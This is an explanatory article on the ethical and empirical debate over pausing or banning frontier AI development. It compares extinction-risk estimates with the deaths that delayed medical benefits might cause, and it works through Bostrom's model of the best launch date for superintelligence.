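# Arguments for and against delaying frontier AI development on moral grounds

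## The proposals to delay AI and who disputes them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work of building more capable ones. Since 2023, scientists, politicians and AI company staff have asked developers to slow or stop this work, chiefly because they think a future system could kill everyone. Others reply that a delay would itself cause deaths, since people would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. The two sides disagree about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is, and about ethics, such as whose deaths count and who may risk other people's lives.

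In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any company or group builds an AI far beyond human ability, using anything like present methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die. They say that they mean this literally and that the world can still prevent it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, and Soares is its president. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us are on course to follow within decades.

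### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence far exceeds that level, though writers define it differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines it as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so under the draft treaty governments would treat any unauthorised training run above a set size as an attempt to build superintelligence. Bostrom defines neither term precisely, because his argument does not depend on exact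 definitions.

Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Existential risk also includes other events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a permanent worldwide tyranny might. Published estimates often blur the two. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if someone builds AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. The wording of both the survey and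 Amodei's estimate allows for disasters short of extinction, so neither figure measures extinction risk alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think doom is close to certain with present methods.

The deaths cited against delay come from background mortality, the rate at which people die of ordinary causes before advanced AI arrives.

### From a two-week hold to an open-ended ban

A delay is anything that makes advanced AI arrive or go into use later than it otherwise would. The proposals differ greatly in how long the delay would last and how many developers it would bind.

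The mildest proposal is to briefly limit how a developer uses a new model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that the company will not use the new model during that time for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

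A pause goes further, because it temporarily stops some training or deployment. One developer can pause alone, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Its leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The disadvantage of slowing down alone is the usual reason for wanting competitors to slow down together. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. These tools, which would make a slowdown possible, do not yet exist, and the employees did not specify when a slowdown should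 start or how long it should last.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter named human cloning and the modification of human embryos among the technologies that society had already put on hold. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or for the withdrawal of products already on the market, as the institute repeated in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*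 (2023).

More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by the time the six months ended in September 2023, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Developers kept building larger models anyway. According to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), by 2025 they had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations each, starting with GPT-4.

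Later proposals would impose much longer delays. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a halt of perhaps ten years. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

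The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly backs the project. Like the statement, the campaign group PauseAI sets no end date. It would let developers train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety.

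Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest measure, a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Under their draft treaty, each government would promise not to develop or deploy it and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and well below the threshold in the 2023 letter. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could produce a dangerous system within the computing limit. As a last resort, they could use force against facilities where a state or company was trying to build superintelligence, even if that state had not signed the treaty.

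The draft treaty has unlimited duration, with a right to withdraw on 12 months' notice. An unlimited halt need not be permanent, and Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and published a fuller version of such an agreement in November 2025, would keep the halt until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. Current AI applications would stay available in the meantime. By contrast, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. Whether a halt is temporary or permanent matters a good deal to anyone counting the deaths a delay would cause.

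### Who stands where in late 2026

Support for a prohibition now extends well beyond MIRI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had 134,015 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's own later count. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex as signatories, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported that five Nobel laureates had signed.

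The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, had both refused to slow AI through regulation as of autumn 2026, according to Nautilus. President Trump has stressed competition with China, according to an Irish Times column, *‘I told you so’ will be too late*. China has called the American companies' talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", in the words of a TechRadar headline, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. These objections concern rivalry between states and do not depend on Bostrom's argument about the 170,000 deaths a day.

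The heads of the laboratories take positions between those of the governments and the advocates of a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress in AI capabilities, and also says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how people build it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

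None of this satisfies people who think the companies' precautions are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the best safety practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate", so he sees little to gain from a race in which rivals copy it. Casar says slowing down is not enough.

Some of those who fear extinction also accept the other side's main point, that delay may mean losing AI's benefits. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that humanity should at least build the ability to hold AI back if evidence shows that survival requires it. He accepts that delay may deprive people alive today of the benefits of safe superintelligence, and he worries that an international slowdown could concentrate power or give authoritarian states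 an advantage. Scher and colleagues put the loss of beneficial AI capabilities first in their list of a halt's drawbacks. Bostrom, on the other side, concedes that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move fast towards AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Hardly anyone in this group defends building at full speed whatever the danger, or thinks that delay has no downsides. Some people on both sides defend a pause of weeks or months, but the two sides seriously disagree about stops that last years or decades.

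### Existing people and possible people

Part of that disagreement comes from two ways of judging an outcome. On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects particular people, which in this debate means people who already exist. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, whoever they turn out to be.

Suppose that a 20-year delay makes human extinction less likely, but that during the delay an 80-year-old woman with heart disease dies of a condition that advanced AI would have cured. The impersonal and person-affecting views both count her loss. Now suppose that there is no delay and the AI kills everyone, so a girl whose parents have not yet been born never exists. The impersonal view counts the loss of the life she would have had, but the person-affecting view leaves it out because there is no such girl for the outcome to be bad for.

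Extinction is terrible on both the person-affecting and impersonal views because it kills everyone now alive. On the impersonal view, it also prevents the lives of a potentially vast number of people in later generations. Bostrom therefore notes that existential risk becomes the central concern from the impersonal perspective, while the risk of individual death stands out from the person-affecting one. His paper adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

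### What each side has to establish

The case for a long delay depends on several claims, and someone could accept one and reject the next:

- Advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone. The chance need not be close to certain, and Scher and colleagues hold that 10% is already unacceptable.
- Waiting makes that chance smaller. This requires somebody to use the time well, and it requires less careful developers not to catch up in the meantime.
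- The fall in risk is worth the deaths that occur during the wait. How large a fall is enough depends partly on whether future generations count.
- Governments or companies may impose the wait on people who would rather take the gamble, among them the old and the gravely ill, who have the least time.

Opponents of a long delay carry burdens of their own:

- Advanced AI would save many people who would otherwise die, and the treatments would reach them in time.
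- The risk of going ahead is low enough to accept for the sake of those lives, or else waiting would reduce it too slowly to be worth the cost.
- Future people either do not count or do not tip the balance towards waiting.
- Somebody is entitled to run the risk on behalf of everyone else, including those who never agreed to it.

Some critics go further and say that people who delay AI are killing the patients it would have cured. That accusation holds only if delaying a cure counts as causing deaths rather than failing to prevent them, or if this distinction between doing and allowing harm carries little moral weight.

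Finally, critics can ask whether people who call for a delay really believe what they say about extinction. Companies that ask for a slower pace go on training models, and a signature or a street protest may do very little by itself to reduce the risk. But a claim can be true even if the person making it is insincere, so even a fair charge of hypocrisy would not settle whether a delay is right.

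## How delay is said to cost lives

In *The Costs of Caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper replied to a critic of that year's calls for an AI moratorium, who had asked supporters to think of people with terminal illnesses, who cannot wait. Piper thought the objection deserved a full hearing. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year bury a child under five. If AI could do everything that today's scientists do, she argued, the world would go from tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions, all better than any human. Anyone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years.

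Piper still wanted AI development to go much more slowly, even though her grandparents were in their nineties and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She judged the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe too high, and she was optimistic that people could learn to build AI systems safely if they had much more time. She wrote the essay partly to correct other advocates of caution, some of whom ask why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys.

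Opponents of delay use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. It runs as follows:

- Huge numbers of people die every day.
- Better medicine could prevent most of those deaths.
- Advanced AI would produce that medicine much sooner than human researchers could alone.
- Delaying AI by a year would delay the medicine by a year.
- The people who die in that extra year are therefore the price of the delay.

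### The arithmetic

Between 150,000 and 170,000 people die each day, or 55 to 62 million a year, which is about 0.7% of the 8.2 billion now alive. If a one-year delay leads to all of those deaths but also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, each percentage point of that reduction saves 82 million lives in expectation. The break-even risk reduction, the fall in extinction risk at which a delay's expected lives saved equal its expected lives lost, is therefore about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%.

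A longer delay needs a larger fall in risk to justify it. The table assumes that each delay postpones the cures by its full length.

| Length of delay | Deaths in that time | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 2.1–2.4 million | 0.03 points |
| 6 months (the 2023 open letter) | 27–31 million | 0.35 points |
| 1 year | 55–62 million | 0.7 points |
| 10 years (the proposed halt on training chips) | 550–620 million | 7 points |
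| 20 years | 1.1–1.2 billion | 14 points |

On these assumptions, a ten-year halt does more harm than good if the extinction risk is below 7% to begin with, even if the halt removes all of that risk. If the risk is 10%, the halt has to remove more than two-thirds of it to be worthwhile.

The exact break-even is slightly lower, because AI can cure people only if it doesn't kill everyone. If a 9% risk remains after the delay, the delay leads to additional deaths only in the other 91% of cases, so the break-even for a one-year delay drops to a little over 0.6 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out future generations and counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5, whereas Bostrom uses life expectancy.

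Most people who die during a pause in AI development would have died without it. Suppose that AI would have brought cures in 2040 and a pause in 2027 moves them to 2041. Someone who dies of cancer in 2027 would not have received the treatment either way. The pause would instead kill people who fall fatally ill around 2040, most of whom are healthy today. Their number is about the same as the number who die during the pause, but it is misleading to describe a patient in a hospice now as someone a pause would kill.

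### Barnett's estimates

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who argues against pausing AI, has done a similar calculation with higher death rates. He started from about 63 million deaths a year, rising to 74 million in 2035, and took 68 million as the average. A ten-year pause would then lose 680 million lives, or 8.3% of everyone alive. If the pause cut extinction risk from 2% to 1%, Barnett found, it would lose about eight times as many lives as it saved. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would lose more lives than it saved, about 1.7% of the population compared with an expected 1%.

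The comparison depends heavily on the 2% risk that he assumed for the sake of argument. If the risk were 20% and a ten-year pause halved it, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused, even at the higher death rates he used.

Elsewhere Barnett has written that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. That figure is too high, since ten years of deaths come to about 0.6 billion at the present rate, or 0.74 billion at the 74 million a year he expects for 2035. Reaching a billion would take sixteen to eighteen years at today's rate. These totals also include some children not yet born, whom his claim excludes. Still, 0.6 billion is several times the number of people killed in both world wars together, so the correction does little to weaken his case if the rest of the reasoning holds.

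### Which deaths medicine could prevent

Piper's phrase "in some sense preventable" is broad. It includes deaths from war, murder and accidents, which medicine can only partly address. Ageing affects the total more. If doctors cure an 85-year-old man of cancer, he may die of heart failure two years later, so the cure has given him two years. But in the arithmetic, he counts as someone who would have lived more or less indefinitely if cancer hadn't killed him.

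Counting the 85-year-old that way is justified only if AI would slow or reverse ageing as well as cure individual diseases. Piper includes ageing among the problems that AI scientists could work on. But this is among the most speculative of the promised benefits, and the case against delay depends on it more than the case for curing any particular disease does. Without it, years of life lost would be a better measure of the harm from delay, and would give more weight to a child with leukaemia than to the 85-year-old.

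### How soon AI could produce cures

The best-known forecast of fast cures comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive on what powerful AI might achieve if everything went right (Amodei, 2024). Its central prediction, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, is that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei said the essay consisted of guesses and acknowledged that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up AI's benefits.

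In July 2026 Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. He was still optimistic in September, when he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, in an essay that also called for slower progress. In *Disease relics*, Reece (2026) quotes a clip from November in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

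There is now some clinical evidence to compare with these forecasts. New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. In Phase I, researchers test safety and dosage on a few dozen people. In Phase II, they test whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and in Phase III they compare it with the alternatives in hundreds or thousands.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda expects the FDA to decide on it in early 2027. It would prevent few deaths, and people dispute whether it is an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

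Rentosertib is a more relevant case, because it treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills patients within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says that AI found the protein to target and designed the molecule. In the company's trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. A Phase III trial began in September 2026 and will treat 320 patients for a year. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* reported that the company expects it to run until the end of 2029.

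Clinical trial success rates suggest that AI has so far helped with one part of drug development. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, against a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase II only about 40% succeeded, which is close to the usual rate by most accounts. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which AI has not yet made much easier to predict.

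Even the Phase I advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the criticism that most AI companies have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

Newer figures look better. In 2026 PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gave AI-focused biotech companies a 45% success rate in Phase II, against 29% for the whole industry. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline, since the FDA's guide to clinical research puts the normal Phase II rate at about 33%, which would make the older 40% an improvement too. The samples are too small to show whether AI drugs succeed more often. Insilico's own chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, says that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few have finished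 late-stage trials.

AI drug companies have also had failures. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy in testing, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

This evidence is a reason to doubt that present tools will produce many cures. It is weaker evidence against Piper's argument, which is about AI that can do the whole job of a biomedical scientist. The molecules in the 2023 figures came from much narrower software. Current drugs tend to fail because of their targets, and a system that understood disease better than any human might choose better ones. Nobody has tested this, so the third step of the argument remains a forecast.

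### Trials and factories

Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for patients to respond to a drug. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the company now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That saves roughly one and a half to three years. But the whole process of developing a drug can take up to 15 years, Bilodeau writes, and the three phases of cancer drug trials take 10.8 years on average. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks, but trials took most of 2020 and supplying the world took much longer.

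Slow medical trials alone do not show that delaying AI would cause fewer deaths than opponents of delay claim, although some advocates of caution draw that conclusion. If a cure needs ten years of testing and AI discovers it in 2031 instead of 2030, patients get it in 2041 instead of 2040, which is still a year later.

If AI designs far more drugs than hospitals have the capacity to test, most new drugs will wait in a queue for trials. A drug designed a year late may then reach patients only a few months late, because it would have spent much of that year waiting anyway. How much a delay in AI would delay treatment therefore depends on what is limiting medical progress at the time, which is hard to know in advance.

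AI might also shorten the trials. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, points out that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. He says he would not be surprised if Phase III results were predictable in five years. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several trials before the results were known, and it has been right in five of six cases, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. It wrongly predicted that pelacarsen, a Novartis heart drug, would succeed.

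Six predictions are far too few to replace a trial. Better predictions could still save a lot of time, since regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates and companies spend years testing the rest. If trials can be made predictable only with advanced AI, delaying AI would also delay faster trials.

### Medical AI without frontier AI

Perhaps the world could stop building frontier AI and keep most of the medical benefits. Many medical AI tools are specialised, and few people fear that they will take over the world. A September 2026 column in Townhall opposes an AI slowdown because it could harm patients, but most of the column's examples are specialised tools. The FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. One newer device reads heart traces and recognises heart attacks that the standard criteria miss. Google's AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect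 gene activity.

The main proposals for a halt would leave existing tools like these in use. If specialised tools could produce the same cures as quickly as frontier AI, halting frontier AI would cause few deaths, and the break-even figure would fall almost to zero.

So far they have not come close to that. Isomorphic Labs, which builds AI for drug design, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial or announcing which drugs it is working on, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. General-purpose systems have also moved into medical research. Townhall mentions an OpenAI case study on using a frontier model to discover antibiotics, and reports that Anthropic set up biology labs days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Piper's hundreds of millions of AI researchers would have to plan experiments,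 interpret surprising results and get treatments through the bureaucracy, and a system that could do all of that would be close to AGI.

A strict halt might hamper specialised AI as well. If chip makers stop producing chips that can train frontier models, medical researchers will have fewer chips to train their own models on. Governments that restrict research into better training methods would also restrict methods that a cancer laboratory could use. Exemptions could reduce the damage, but regulators would have to police them, because some biological AI is itself dangerous. A model as good with viral genomes as chatbots are with language could help someone design a pandemic virus.

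Specialised AI is therefore a partial substitute for frontier AI. Researchers would keep using it alongside ordinary methods during a halt, which weakens the claim that every year without frontier progress is a year without medical progress. But specialised AI's record so far does not justify assuming that a halt would do no harm.

### Cures that do not reach people

Tuberculosis has been curable since the mid-twentieth century, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Most of those who die are poor, and many never get a diagnosis or cannot finish the treatment. Many of the children in Piper's figure also die of conditions that doctors in rich countries routinely prevent or treat. Critics of the argument that delay costs lives ask why a cure discovered by AI would be more likely to reach such people, particularly if a company owns it and can charge what it likes.

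AI could help with more than discovery. Piper expects economic growth to make medicine affordable to people who cannot buy it now, and AI systems might also plan supply chains or help a village nurse diagnose patients. All of this is possible, but it also depends on decisions about prices, aid and public spending that governments and companies already make badly, and might keep making badly even if better technology gave them cheaper options.

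The objection reduces the toll only slightly. Five million child deaths are about 8 or 9% of all deaths in a year, so removing them all from the calculation would lower the one-year break-even from about 0.7 points to a little over 0.6. Most people die as adults, many of them of heart disease, cancer and dementia, which still kill people in countries with good hospitals. Unequal access to medicine would matter more if most of the world also had to wait decades for new treatments for those diseases.

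### The toll after discounts

A rough way to allow for these doubts is to multiply the toll by two fractions: the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent, and the share of the delay that patients would feel, given that other medical research would continue. If both are one half, a one-year halt would lead to about 15 million deaths, and it would have to lower extinction risk by a little under 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it loses. For a ten-year halt, the figures are about 150 million deaths and about 1.8 points.

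Nobody has measured either fraction, and one half is only an example. Someone who expects AI to end ageing soon after it arrives will put both much closer to one. But even if the deaths from delay are only a tenth of the full toll, a ten-year halt would mean about 60 million deaths. Supporters of such a halt would then have to expect it to lower extinction risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, unless they also count future generations.

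## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom looks for the launch date for superintelligence that would give people who are already alive the longest lives on average. This goes further than counting deaths, which can show how large a fall in risk would justify a delay of a given length, but not which length is best. He treats the launch as a single event, but expects the same reasoning to apply if superintelligence comes into use gradually.

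Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because people who decline to play will still die of something else. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and without a bypass operation she can expect to live for only several more months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die before then.

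The surgery analogy is useful for thinking about timing but less so for who should decide, because the patient chooses for herself and nobody else dies if the surgeon makes a mistake.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, rounding the difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

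If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect to live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because it could not stop ageing, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. That is still more than three times the 10% risk that many experts estimate, according to Scher and colleagues.

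The general rule is that launching now raises expected lifespan, adjusted for quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, so 40 remaining years gives an m₀ of 1/40 (2.5%) and 1,400 years gives an m₁ of 1/1,400 (0.07%). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ afterwards. If q₁ is twice q₀, a year of life after the launch is worth two before it.

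| Average years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Someone who doubts that AI would end ageing can therefore still reach a threshold above 90% by assuming that life after the launch would be ten times better. Nobody has good evidence for either assumption. The choice is also artificial, because nobody has a superintelligence to launch today and most proposals for a halt would let development resume one day.

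### Choosing a date

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Let p₀ be the extinction risk of launching today, and let g be the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. If p₀ is 50% and g is 10%, the risk is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. To treat this as a smooth decline, he converts g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. The risk of launching after t years is then

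p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt)

and the average remaining life of people now alive is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The first part of the sum is the time people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years people would then live.

The best date is the one at which waiting slightly longer would neither raise nor lower this average. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero and simplifying gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

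p(t*) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The time it takes for the risk to fall that far is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the risk is already below the stopping level, the formula gives a negative number and the best choice is to launch immediately.

With safety progress of 10% a year, the stopping level is 0.0243 divided by 0.1304, or about 18.6%. Under the model, it is best to launch at once if today's risk is below that level. If the risk is 20%, the best wait is about 8 months. If it is 50%, the best wait is about 9.4 years, close to the proposed ten-year halt on training chips.

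At a risk of 18.6%, another year of safety work would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people would die, but about a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 points. At a risk of 50%, a year of work would remove 5 points, much more than the loss from waiting.

The risk level at which it is best to launch does not depend on the starting risk. Whether the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% or 99%, the best time to launch is when it falls to 18.6%. "Optimal" in this model means the longest average life, so an optimal launch can still be very dangerous.

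In the model, a government that repeated the calculation every year would eventually launch, because the risk keeps falling towards a fixed level. Some readers have worried that it would keep postponing the launch, since the people alive at the time would always have about 40 years left to live. But a government that started with a 50% risk and repeated the calculation three years later would find it had 6.4 years left to wait.

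### Fast and slow safety work

The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. For each rate, the table gives the stopping level and the best wait from three starting levels of risk.

| Risk removed each year | Stopping level | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 14.3 years |
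| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety researchers remove 90% of the remaining risk each year, they remove 99% of the original risk in two years, and there is little reason to wait longer. If they remove only 1% a year, waiting a decade reduces a 50% risk to about 45%, while at the model's death rate more than a fifth of the people now alive die. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, and it occurs when researchers remove between 7 and 8% of the remaining risk each year.

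A person can therefore favour an early launch because they are optimistic about safety research or because they have given up on it. If safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is best in the model even at a 95% risk, as the mathematician Olle Haggstrom notes in a commentary on the paper. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch. At a 99% risk the average falls to 14 years, so it is best never to launch.

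Bostrom's model implies a long wait for people who think doom is nearly certain and expect slow progress. With a starting risk of 99%, the wait is 35.5 years if progress is 1% a year and 58 years if it is 0.1%. His table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% with 1% progress, the same as for 80%. This looks like a misprint, because his formula gives about 31 years for 95%.

### Impatience, quality and caution

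So far, a year of life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3%, so a year of life 23 years from now is worth about half as much as a year now. The model already includes the chance of dying before then, so the discount represents pure impatience.

Discounting makes superintelligence less attractive because most of its benefit lies centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 present years, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. The discount rate also appears in the denominator of the stopping formula, with m₀ and r. With 10% safety progress, discounting lowers the stopping level from 18.6% to 15.1%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from 8 months to about 2.6 years.

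Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now. People would then lose more by waiting, so the best choice at a 20% risk is again to launch immediately. But further improvements in quality have less and less effect. With 10% safety progress and a 3% discount rate, an immediate launch can't be justified if the risk is above about 34%, no matter how good life after it would be. When life after the launch would be that good, the best choice depends on the chance of reaching it, which waiting improves.

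Impatience can favor either a later or an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be longer but no better, an impatient person waits longer because the extra centuries matter less to them. If life would be much better from the first day, they want the launch sooner.

The last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, as Bostrom points out. He therefore lets additional years lose value as a life gets longer, using the function

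u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the number of years a person gets, after the adjustments for quality and impatience, and γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is zero, every year counts equally. His main value is 0.26, from studies in health economics of how people value length of life.

A person with that value of γ would turn down the coip flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years, since twice the years are worth about 1.67 times as much to them. Many people would probably refuse that gamble too, so that value of γ represents only modest caution.

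The table shows the best wait after each change, with 10% safety progress throughout.

| Version of the model | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after the launch | none | 6.7 years |
| And extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

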